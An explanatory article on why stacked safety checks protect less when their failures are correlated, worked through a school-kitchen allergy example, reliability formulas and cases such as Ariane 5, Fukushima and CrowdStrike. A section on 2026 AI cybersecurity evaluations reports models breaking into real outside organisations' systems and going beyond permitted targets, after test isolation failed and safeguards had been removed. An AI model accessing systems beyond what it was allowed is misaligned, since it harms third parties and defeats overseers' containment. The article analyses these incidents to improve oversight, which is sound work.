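# Stacking Safety Checks: Why Each Added Check Protects Less, and How to Tell When a Stack Has Stopped Helping

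## What a stack of checks is expected to do

A safety check is any step meant to catch a dangerous error or action before it does harm. It can be carried out by a person, such as a pharmacist rereading a prescription, or by a device or computer program. Organisations that fear a serious failure rarely trust a single check. They build a stack, a set of checks arranged so that harm follows only if all of them miss, and they often respond to a new worry by adding another. Nobody can tell how much protection a stack gives by counting its checks, because that depends on how often they miss the same cases, which takes more work to find out.

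### Two checks in a school kitchen

A school kitchen cooks for a child with a peanut allergy. The cook reads the ingredients of every dish before it goes out, and a teacher checks the plate again at the table. Suppose 100 dishes containing peanut, the dangerous cases, turn up over several years and the cook lets 10 through. A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through when used alone, so the cook's miss rate is 10%. Suppose the teacher, working alone, would also let 10 of the 100 through.

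The child is in danger only from dishes that both the cook and the teacher miss. The share of the 100 dishes that both miss is the joint miss rate, which can't be calculated from the two 10% figures alone. It depends on how the teacher does on the 10 dishes that got past the cook. The conditional miss rate is how often a check misses the cases that earlier checks missed. If the teacher stops 9 of the 10, the conditional miss rate is 10%, and one of the original 100 dishes reaches the child.

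But suppose both rely on the packet label, and the cook missed the 10 dishes because the manufacturer had left peanut off it. The teacher then misses all 10 as well. The conditional miss rate is 100%, the joint miss rate is still 10%, and the second check catches nothing, even though a trial of the teacher alone would have shown a 90% success rate.

As a formula:

joint miss rate = m₁ × c₂ × c₃ × …

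Here m₁ is the first check's miss rate, and c₂, c₃, ... are the later checks' conditional miss rates, each measured over the cases that every earlier check missed. The formula holds for any stack. In the special case of statistical independence, a check is as likely to miss a case the others missed as any other case. Its conditional miss rate therefore equals its ordinary miss rate, so one can multiply the ordinary miss rates instead.

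### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Safety engineers call the strategy of stacking checks defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from the US nuclear regulator, which calls for several layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The paper identifies the same idea under other names in aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear weapons. In all these fields, failure does serious harm, the systems are complicated, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

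The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a stricter version. Its safety principles, which the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) restates, call for "consecutive and independent levels of protection", all of which would have to fail before people or the environment came to harm. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, lists the five levels: prevent departures from normal operation, detect and control them, keep them from damaging the reactor core, limit the accident, and limit the effects of any radiation released. (The last two reduce harm that is already under way, so they are not checks in the sense used here.)

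The IAEA's definition includes independence between the levels, which designers have to achieve because having five levels does not guarantee it. In its 2024 report, the agency's advisory group reviewed more than 25 years of experience and concluded that the concept was sound but that the industry needed to apply it better, starting by making the levels adequately independent.

Outside engineering, people mostly know the idea through the Swiss cheese model. In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, the University of Manchester psychologist James Reason (2000) compared each defence to a slice of cheese. Some slices are alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people such as surgeons or pilots, and some are procedures. Every slice has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but when holes in many slices briefly line up, the hazard can reach the victim.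 Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the model, show that it took about ten years to develop and owed a good deal to John Wreathall.

*Hot cheese*, a later medical paper that proposes a replacement for the model, acknowledges that critics have called the model simple and static. "Static" describes the drawing better than it describes Reason's text, where the holes keep moving. Reason did not think the holes line up by chance, but a viewer of the drawing can easily assume they do, which is a weakness when using it to judge a stack. He traced holes partly to what he called latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which result from decisions by designers and managers and lie dormant for years. One such condition can open holes in several slices at once. He also observed that mishaps recur in patterns, because the same circumstances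 lead different people to make similar errors.

AI developers have adopted the same strategy. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether different techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm would fail together. They note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind cites it as a way to guard against misuse.

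### What multiplication promises

The US Transportation Security Administration counts 20 layers of aviation security in its *Inside Look* and compares them to a very complex combination safe. On its archived page *Layers of Security*, the agency wrote that each layer alone can stop an attack and that in combination "their security value is multiplied".

Such claims rest on the multiplication rule, which Sakharov (2026) sets out in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The probability of harm is the probability that a dangerous sequence would lead to harm with no barriers in place, multiplied by each barrier's probability of failing when needed. This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, which Sakharov calls a strong assumption. A thief who learns one number of a safe's combination still has to find the others,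 but an attacker may choose a way past one security layer because it also avoids the next.

Even if the checks are independent, each added check stops fewer cases than the one before. The table shows what happens to 100 dangerous cases as they pass through five independent checks, each of which misses 10% of the cases that reach it.

| Check | Dangerous cases that reach it | Cases it stops | Cases still getting through |
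|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

Fractions of a case are averages. The third check, for example, stops an average of 9 cases in every 1,000. Each check still stops 90% of the cases that reach it, but fewer cases reach each later check.

A fourth check cuts the remaining risk tenfold, which is an argument for adding it, but it stops only about one dangerous case in 1,100, which is an argument against. Which figure should carry more weight depends on the number of dangerous cases and the harm each would do. For an organisation that faces a million dangerous cases a year, the fourth check would stop 900 of them, which may well justify its cost. An organisation that faces 100 a year would wait about eleven years for the check to stop one.

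### From one in ten billion to one in ten

Dung and Mai use a longer stack to show how much its protection depends on independence. They compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of ten that each fail 10% of the time, supposing that harm requires all ten to fail. If the ten are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail together, the joint miss rate stays at 10%, which is no better than using one of them alone and ten times worse than the single technique they replaced.

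Both stacks have the same number of checks and the same individual miss rates. They differ only in their conditional miss rates, which are 10% at every step in one and 100% in the other. A real stack usually falls between these extremes.

Analysts of human error in nuclear plants have long had a rough scale for the ground in between. It comes from a 1983 handbook method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite its five equations as one:

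conditional failure rate = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is a person's ordinary failure rate on a task, and a is the degree of dependence on an earlier task that has already failed, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The handbook's three intermediate levels are 0.05, about 0.14 and 0.5. For a reviewer who ordinarily misses 10% of errors, the chance of missing an error that the earlier reviewer also missed is 10%, 14.5%, 22.9%, 55% and 100% at the five levels. If the earlier reviewer also misses 10%, the share of errors that both miss rises from 1% to 1.5%, 2.3%, 5.5% and finally 10%.

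These numbers illustrate the size of the effect but are poor evidence about any particular stack. Yang and Park point out that the handbook's levels had no documented basis and came with advice to revise them once data came in. Analysts have still used them unchanged for over four decades.

A single rate for the whole stack can mislead in another way, because conditional miss rates tend to climb from one check to the next. Sakharov gives a formula for two barriers that share a weakness:

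joint miss rate = q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂

Here q is the probability that one shared cause defeats both barriers (a common-cause failure), and m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates when that cause is absent. If q is 1% and each check in a longer stack misses 10% of the remaining cases, then every check misses the same one of 100 dangerous cases. The second check misses 18% of the cases that reach it, the third 55% and the fourth 92%, because earlier checks remove the detectable cases and leave a growing share that no check can catch. With ten checks the joint miss rate is still about 1%, a hundred million times what the multiplication rule gives.

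In the shared-weakness stack, the first four checks catch 89.1, 8.9, 0.89 and 0.09 cases, compared with 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.09 in the independent stack. A manager who looked only at these catches could not tell the two stacks apart, although after four checks the shared-weakness stack lets through about a hundred times as many cases.

Nuclear engineers have learned to distrust very small calculated numbers. The IAEA's advisory group expected future large plants to suffer severe core damage less than once in 100,000 years of operation, and it warned in 1996 that figures much smaller than its targets would be hard to validate. Those figures are rates per year, while a stack's miss rate is a share of dangerous cases, but both are hard to validate when they are very small. Confirming a joint miss rate of one in ten billion by observation would require testing the stack on billions of dangerous cases.

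In 1961 a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. According to Ee and colleagues, one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. One mechanism disengaged in the fall, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the last one held. They conclude that one layer, or even a handful, is too few for such a system. That is reasonable, but the accident also suggests a limit to adding layers. The same accident that made the mechanisms necessary disabled most of them, and a fifth mechanism vulnerable to the same break-up would have added little.

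### Independent people, dependent misses

"Independent" also has an everyday meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. A manager who orders an independent review usually wants different people to do it, perhaps from another department or an outside supplier. This is organisational independence, which has its own formal standards. NASA's *IV&V Overview* explains the standard for independent verification and validation, in which a separate team examines software. The engineering association IEEE divides the team's independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called independence the most misunderstood feature of such reviews and explained it as the team's freedom to work without interference or restraint.

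A team with all of that freedom can still miss what the first team missed, because both may have learned from the same textbook or be working from the same faulty specification. Technical independence comes closest to dealing with this, since the reviewers bring their own expertise, but people who gained their expertise in the same place can have the same gaps. In the school kitchen, the cook and the teacher could work for different employers and never speak to each other, and the wrong label would still mislead them both.

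Shared equipment raises the same problem. Sakharov notes that monitoring systems at the collider may detect trouble through different physical signals yet rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes a similar point about the barriers that protect nuclear sites. They are layered but not independent, because each can only detect or delay an intruder and all of them need somebody to respond. Buying the fence and the alarm from different suppliers does not remove that shared need.

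Organisational independence is still worth having because it removes one important shared cause, a boss or a budget that pushes every reviewer towards approval, but not the others. Even without it, two colleagues at neighbouring desks can come close to statistical independence if one reads the label and the other tests the food for peanut protein.

### False security

False security means trusting a stack more than its protection justifies. A weak stack does not cause this if people know how weak it is. For example, if a school knows that its teacher is only rereading the cook's label, it can keep doubtful dishes away from the child altogether. But if the school multiplies the two miss rates, it will believe that one peanut dish in 100 gets through when ten do. It may then start serving dishes it used to hold back, which would leave the child worse off than with the cook alone.

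## Tracing what the checks have in common

Before any packet was mislabelled, the school could have found its weak point by asking the cook and the teacher where each of them looks for peanut. Both would have named the label. The same question works for any stack, as long as someone asks it about every check and also asks what else each check depends on. Two checks may share a supplier, a power cable or a manager who can call both of them off.

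### Ten questions about each check

Suppose the cook and the teacher each read the label, and the school adds two more checks. A menu program searches the manufacturers' ingredient lists for peanut, and the cook dips a test strip for peanut protein into a sample of the finished dish. An assessor, perhaps the school nurse, records ten things about each check.

| | Cook reads label | Teacher reads label | Menu program | Test strip |
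|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Packet label | Packet label | Manufacturer's ingredient list | Cooked food |
| Specification | Allergy list | Allergy list | Allergy list | Allergy list |
| Builder | Kitchen manager | School nurse | Software firm | Strip maker |
| Supplier | Catering company | School | Catering company | Catering company |
| Method | Reading | Reading | Word search | Chemical reaction |
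| Location | Kitchen | Dining room | Kitchen office | Kitchen |
| Power or network | None | None | Both | None |
| Maintenance | Training by kitchen manager | Training by school nurse | Updates from software firm | Cook replaces old strips |
| Timing | Before cooking | At the table | During menu planning | After cooking |
| Who can override it | Kitchen manager | Head teacher | Kitchen manager | Kitchen manager |

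The specification defines the cases a check must catch. In this example, it is the list of children with allergies. The builder designs the check, and the supplier provides the person or product that carries it out.

An entry that appears more than once in the same row may point to a shared cause. All four checks depend on the allergy list, and the kitchen manager can call off three of them. Entries that look different can also have the same origin. For example, the manufacturer may prepare the label and the ingredient list from one recipe file. The assessor therefore has to find the source of each entry, and then find what that source was based on.

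Tracing causes back far enough connects all four checks, since they all happen in one school. It is sensible to stop at a cause that would remove the danger along with the checks. For example, a fire that closes the kitchen disables every check, but it also means nobody serves the child a peanut dish that day.

### Building and reading the grid

The assessor next lists possible causes of failure and asks, for each check, whether it would still stop a dish containing peanut.

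| Possible cause | Cook | Teacher | Program | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer leaves peanut out of its recipe file | Misses | Misses | Misses | Works |
| Allergy list omits the child | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Kitchen manager waives checks on a busy day | Misses | Works | Misses | Misses |
| Wholesaler sends a substitute product after menu planning | Works | Works | Misses | Works |
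| Strips are out of date | Works | Works | Works | Misses |
| Serving spoon carries peanut from another dish | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

Two problems can get past every check. If the allergy list omits the child, nobody knows that the child's plate needs checking. If a dirty spoon contaminates the plate after the cook has tested the food, the label and the ingredient list won't reveal it, even though both are correct. A second brand of test strip would help with neither problem. Calling parents each term could correct the list, and using a separate spoon for the child's meal would prevent that contamination without adding a check.

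Comparing the grid's columns shows that every cause that defeats the cook also defeats the menu program, and a late substitution defeats only the program. Against these six causes, then, the program adds nothing to the cook's check. But the grid leaves out one-off lapses of attention, so the program may still catch a label that the cook misreads, and the school shouldn't discard it on this evidence.

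The assessor should also look for pairs of causes that together cover every column. For example, all four checks miss the peanut if the manufacturer fails to list it and either the strips are out of date or the kitchen manager waives the checks that day. A pair matters less if its causes would occur together only by chance. If one cause tends to bring about the other, the combination should have its own row.

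### Two computers running the same program

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a backup that the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software.

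The backup shut down because a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed had grown too large for the software to convert. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the rocket swerved to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

A backup unit protects against random hardware faults, which are unlikely to strike both units at once. The Board found that the programme had a culture of addressing only such faults. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software error, on the assumption that the other would keep working. But both units contained the same design error and received much the same flight data, so the backup offered no protection.

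The tests also shared a gap, as none of them ran the real units on Ariane 5's trajectory. The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose flight path could not push the number past the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, but the project's partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the units' specification. Full flight simulations could have found the error, but engineers used software stand-ins for the real units. The Board criticised the assumption behind this choice, that earlier testing or service on Ariane 4 had already validated the units. After the accident, simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

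Engineers had come close to finding the problem. They identified seven variables that could cause this type of error but protected only four, because the computer had a workload limit and they believed the other three, including the one that failed, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The source code did not record the reason, and the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. In a grid for Ariane 5, the specification would have been the row to worry about, because the missing trajectory affected both the units and the tests meant to qualify them.

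### Backup power at Fukushima

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and cooling systems usually need electricity. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six outside power lines, emergency supplies on site and systems that ran on direct current. When the earthquake struck in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down and cooling began. But the earthquake also cut all six lines, and the tsunami that followed knocked out all but one of the emergency alternating-current supplies, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). The water also disabled nearly all the other electrical systems and cut the plant off from the sea water that carried away its heat, and eventually the instruments failed too.

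Six power lines protect well against a fault in one of them, and on-site generators protect well against a grid failure. The supplies varied in type, but their location was less reassuring. The agency attributed part of the damage to the plant's layout and part to the absence of reliable flood defences.

Someone using a grid with separate rows for earthquake and flood could still have missed how serious this was. The earthquake row would show the outside lines failing while the emergency supplies worked, and the flood row might show the reverse. Only a row for both together would show the plant losing almost everything. Multiplying the chances of the two events would not give the chance of both happening, because the earthquake caused the tsunami. The agency therefore urged regulators to look at combinations of external events as well as single ones.

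The agency concluded that the danger went unaddressed because the plant lacked an adequate basis for safe operation. Engineers design a plant to withstand a defined set of events, called its design basis. If that set leaves out a flood of a certain height, they can meet every requirement and still put several backups where such a flood would reach them.

### One choice of test data at CrowdStrike

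On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update that made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update made a program on those computers try to read the 21st item in a list of only 20.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the mismatch to February, when the company introduced a new type of detection rule. A definitions file specified 21 inputs for such rules, but the program's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, because the program did not need to read that input. In July, an engineer's rule required a specific value there for the first time.

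By then the mismatch had passed several checks.

| Check | Why the mismatch got past it |
|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | The 12 fixed test cases had wildcards in the 21st place |
| Stress test | The test rule accepted any value |
| First rules sent to customers | They had wildcards in the 21st place |
| Validator program in July | It relied on the definitions file, which specified 21 inputs |

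The table shows two shared causes. The wildcards kept both the tests and the first releases from exposing the same problem. CrowdStrike's validator failed for a different reason: it checked rules against the definitions file that was the source of the mistake. The tool engineers used to write rules relied on the same file, so a rule could be wrong and still match it perfectly.

The company attributed the crash to a "confluence" of issues: the mismatch, a missing safeguard against reading past the end of the list, and the lack of a test with a specific value in the 21st place. That is accurate, but the failure was less coincidental than "confluence" suggests. Much the same choice of test data explains why the mismatch went unnoticed through the automated tests, the stress test and the first releases. Each success must have looked like further evidence that the new rules were safe, and success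 on customers' computers would have been especially convincing.

Some of CrowdStrike's repairs address this particular mistake: the company now compares the number of inputs when it builds the program and tests every field with something other than a wildcard. It also releases updates in stages, sending each one to a few computers first and to more only if those keep running. Staged release can reveal a crash from any cause, even if the definitions file is wrong, because it relies on how real computers behave.

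### Four AI companies and one testing contractor

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Many of these cases involved Irregular, a contractor that builds simulated networks for models to attack.

Anthropic's cases belong in this group by the company's own account. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, places all three incidents in Irregular's test environment or in a model's interaction with it. OpenAI (2026) reported a case there on 4 August. Meta reported one the next day, and a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) notes that Meta's case, too, involved a misconfiguration by Irregular. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems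 in May during an Irregular test, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the test networks sealed off from the internet, and their models were told that they were, but the connection was open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic reviewed its old tests in July. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April.

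The network's isolation mattered more because the testers had deliberately removed other protection. Companies run such tests without the safeguards they put on public versions so that they can measure what a model can do. Anthropic said that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and that leaving them out is safe only if the test is properly contained. It also said that either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by verifying the internet connections beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly.

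Monitoring would have been hard. Irregular, the contractor, explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, nearly all of them legitimate, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of them. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The false belief that the network was sealed would have made monitoring harder still. It led the models to mistake real organisations for part of the exercise, and a reviewer who shared it could easily have made the same mistake. Isolation and review were supposed to be separate protections, but review depended partly on knowing whether the isolation worked.

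Time pressure may have been another shared cause. Irregular said its evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, is quoted in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* as blaming human error and time pressure. A short deadline can rush both the person who configures a network and the person who verifies it.

Any one of the four companies' tests could do harm by itself, so the tests did not form a single stack. But a contractor that serves all four companies can expose them all to one mistake, and no company could see this by looking only at its own tests. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the public then learned of the cases one company at a time over seven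 weeks. A company that felt safer because its competitors used the same contractor would have been counting the same protection several times.

Accounts differ on how much the incidents had in common. Irregular maintained that all the disclosures referred to one underlying issue, which began with a single test scenario in which a made-up company turned out to share its name with a real internet address. Anthropic said that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and it described the matching name in only one of them. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. He has a point, and the grid needs separate rows for the open connection and the matching name, because a better way of choosing fictional names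 would leave the connection open.

Changing contractors would not remove the wider problem either. OpenAI also described tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models went beyond their permitted targets after the testers deliberately opened the internet connection. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers events in October 2026 during an evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs.

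A customer can still ask for better records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the incidents, notes that a contract can define the permitted targets correctly while the test environment is misconfigured. It recommends that every evaluation leave a record, so that a customer can later find out whether a faulty configuration affected its tests.

### Causes that nobody lists

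The grid covers only the causes that somebody thinks of. Few people would list volcanic ash among the things an airliner's engines share. An assessor can reduce this problem by starting with the ten recorded items instead of trying to imagine accidents, and asking what would happen if each shared item were wrong, missing, late or out of action. CrowdStrike's staff could have asked what would happen if the definitions file contained an error without foreseeing a missing 21st input.

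Even when a cause is on the grid, the answer entered for it can be wrong. The Ariane engineers considered the variable that later failed and decided it was safe. It therefore helps to write down the argument behind each "works" and show it to someone who did not build the check. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended including people from outside the project in reviews and having them examine the substance of the arguments, rather than just confirm that the verification had been done.

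### Why accident reports cannot give the frequency

Accident reports are good evidence that checks can fail together, and they help an assessor fill in a grid, but they don't show how often this happens because investigators write them about stacks that failed. When a second check stops an error that the first one missed, there is usually no accident and no public inquiry. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concentrated on the one problem that got through, and mentioned only in passing that reviews in a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures".

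The shared-weakness example from the previous section, with its 1% shared cause and 10% miss rates, shows how misleading this selection can be. Out of 10,000 dangerous cases, two checks let through about 199, 100 because of the shared cause and 99 by coincidence. Four checks let through about 101, and the shared cause still accounts for 100 of them.

Shared causes occur at a rate of 1% in both stacks. They account for half the failures of the shorter stack and 99% of the failures of the longer one, because the longer stack has fewer failures without a shared cause. Someone who read only the accident reports might wrongly conclude that shared causes were more common in the longer stack.

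Investigators also have to decide what counts as a cause. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997), a conference paper, interpreted the Board's account of the accident as blaming poor software engineering, but inferred different "real" causes from the same account by taking a systems-engineering perspective. A count of causes across many such reports would therefore partly reflect the professions of the people who wrote them.

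Anthropic's review is more helpful than most accident reports because it includes the total number of test runs examined. The company found that six of 141,006 runs had led to unauthorised access, or about 1 in 23,500. But that rate covers all runs, most of which may never have put an outside organisation at risk. To calculate a joint miss rate, one would also need to know how many times a model tried to reach an outside system and a check stopped it.

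## Estimating how far the checks fail together

A grid of shared causes can show the school that its two label readers might miss the same dish, but not how often they will. The school needs a rough estimate of that to judge whether the second reader is worth having. Reliability engineers have worked on such estimates since the 1970s, first for duplicate equipment and later for software and people. Their methods are based on different explanations of why checks fail together, so the right method depends on which explanation fits the stack.

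### Duplicate alarms and the beta factor

Suppose the school kitchen has a gas alarm that fails to sound for 1% of leaks, and the school is considering a second one of the same model. Some of the first alarm's failures have causes that affect it alone, such as a loose wire. Others have causes that would also disable the second alarm, such as a bad batch of sensors or a maintenance firm that calibrates both alarms wrongly. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its duplicates.

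If one alarm's miss rate is m, shared causes account for βm of it and separate causes for the remaining (1 − β)m. All n alarms stay silent if a shared cause strikes, or if each of them happens to fail for a reason of its own:

joint miss rate = βm + [(1 − β)m]ⁿ

With m = 0.01 and β = 0.1, two alarms fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. Three fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.00100. If the alarms were independent, the probabilities would be 0.0001 and 0.000001. The table shows the same calculation in leaks missed per million.

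| Alarms | Missed if β = 0.1 | Missed if independent |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 1,081 | 100 |
| Three | 1,001 | 1 |
| Four | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The second alarm is worth adding in either column. With two alarms, though, shared causes account for 1,000 of the 1,081 missed leaks, and a third alarm can only help with the other 81. The school would do better to reduce β. Two alarms with a β of 0.05 would miss about 590 leaks per million, fewer than any number of alarms would miss with a β of 0.1.

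Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, concluded in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that adding more than two or three identical units usually makes a system little more reliable, because duplication cannot bring the failure probability below that of the common causes. His remedies lower β: components with different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation and shielding, and no shared control, power or location.

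Jones's conclusion applies only when individual units seldom fail and common causes are significant, a condition that fits good hardware better than people reading labels. If β is still 0.1 but a single check misses 30% of dangerous cases, two checks together miss 10.3%, three miss 5.0% and four miss 3.5%. The third check halves the remaining risk, and the fourth removes more than a quarter of what is left.

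### Where beta values come from

Ideally, an engineer estimates β from failure records by counting the failures whose cause also disabled the duplicates. Jones says common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, the value used above. This is a reasonable starting point for equipment when nothing better is available, but the value for a particular pair of alarms could be well above or below it.

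Signoret and Leroy (2020), in *Dependent and Common Cause Failures*, stress that operators in several countries need to pool their records. One company's records can leave β very uncertain. Suppose a company has records of 30 alarm failures and decides that three of them had a shared cause. Its estimate of β is 0.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.27. For two alarms that each miss 1% of leaks, the joint miss rate could then be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.27%. The company would need many more failures to narrow that range, and these would take longer to accumulate if its alarms were good.

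The count also depends on judgement. If dust blocks one alarm in March and its duplicate in April, one engineer may record a shared cause and another may record two separate failures. Companies with too few records use generic figures or checklists instead, and a generic β comes from equipment that other people installed and maintained.

The model is rough even when β is well measured, and *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from the reliability software maker ReliaSoft, describes it as an approximation. The formula assumes that every shared cause silences all the alarms at once, but a careless technician might miscalibrate only three out of four. More elaborate models give separate probabilities for two, three and four failures, but they need even more data. A single β also makes sense only for duplicates. The cook and the test strip fail at different rates for different reasons, so the share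 of the cook's misses that the strip would repeat may differ from the share of the strip's misses that the cook would repeat.

### Hard cases

Checks can also miss the same cases without sharing a part, a supplier or a manager, because cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the others.

Suppose that 90% of the peanut dishes come in packets with "peanut" in plain print, and that 1% of label readers would miss it on any given packet. The other 10% list it under a less familiar name, such as groundnut or arachis, and 80% of readers would miss it. One reader, picked at random, misses this share of all the peanut dishes:

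0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089, or 8.9%

Now the school adds a second reader who trained elsewhere and has never met the first. On any one packet the two are independent, so the chance that both miss it is 0.01² for plain print and 0.8² for an unfamiliar name. Over all the dishes, the joint miss rate is:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, or 6.4%

Multiplying the two overall miss rates would have given 0.8%. With a third reader the joint miss rate is 5.1%, where multiplication gives 0.07%.

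The gap arises because a dish that the first reader missed is probably a hard one, with an unfamiliar name on the packet. Only 10% of the peanut dishes are hard in this way, but they make up 90% of the dishes that the first reader missed. So the second reader, who would miss 8.9% of an ordinary batch, misses 72% of these.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for programs that separate teams write to the same requirements. Write θ for the difficulty of a case, meaning the share of all the checks people might build that would miss it. One check's miss rate is the average of θ over all cases. Two separately built checks both miss a given case with probability θ², so their joint miss rate is the average of θ². Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, it follows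 that:

joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of difficulty

In the label example, that is 0.008 + 0.056 = 0.064. The first term is the product of the two checks' failure rates, and the second can't be negative. Two checks built this way therefore fail independently, on average, only if every case is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Failures can be rare without being independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program handles the same 99% of demands correctly. A program picked at random fails on 0.58% of demands. If programs failed independently, a random pair would fail together on about 0.003% of demands. The pair actually fails together on 0.37%, more than a hundred times as often, because the failures are concentrated in a few hard demands.

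This explanation also leads to a different forecast from the beta factor's. The joint miss rate for gas alarms soon levels off, but for label readers it keeps falling, though slowly, because each new reader has a 20% chance of recognising the unfamiliar name. The school would need twelve readers to get below the 0.8% that multiplication gave for two.

Eckhardt and Lee's own examples are for voting systems, which follow the majority of several programs. In one example, a designer who assumed the programs fail independently would have expected five of them to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but it took seventeen. If most programs get a case wrong, adding more programs to the vote also makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A stack doesn't have this problem because any one check can stop the dish.

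The formula explains why separate teams aren't enough, but a designer with two programs can't use it to find out how good that pair is. It gives the average over all the pairs of checks that people might build, and a particular pair may overlap more than that or hardly at all. The variance is also very difficult to know in advance because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, measuring the difficulty of even one case would require trying a large number of separately built checks on it.

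### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of whether separate teams are enough came a year later. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority. Airbus already used two programs of different origin to control the A310's wing slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg. Much of the case for such systems depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

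John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to examine simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it joined the experiment. They gave each program a different set of tests so that a shared set would not weed out common mistakes.

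They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 cases.

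The difference is greater for larger groups of programs. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million cases. In the experiment, this happened on 704 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the result was about 100 standard deviations from the prediction, far more than that level requires.

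Pairs of programs differed widely in how often they failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. As a backup, the Irvine program would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures, even though it was right 99.9% of the time. Other pairs never failed together.

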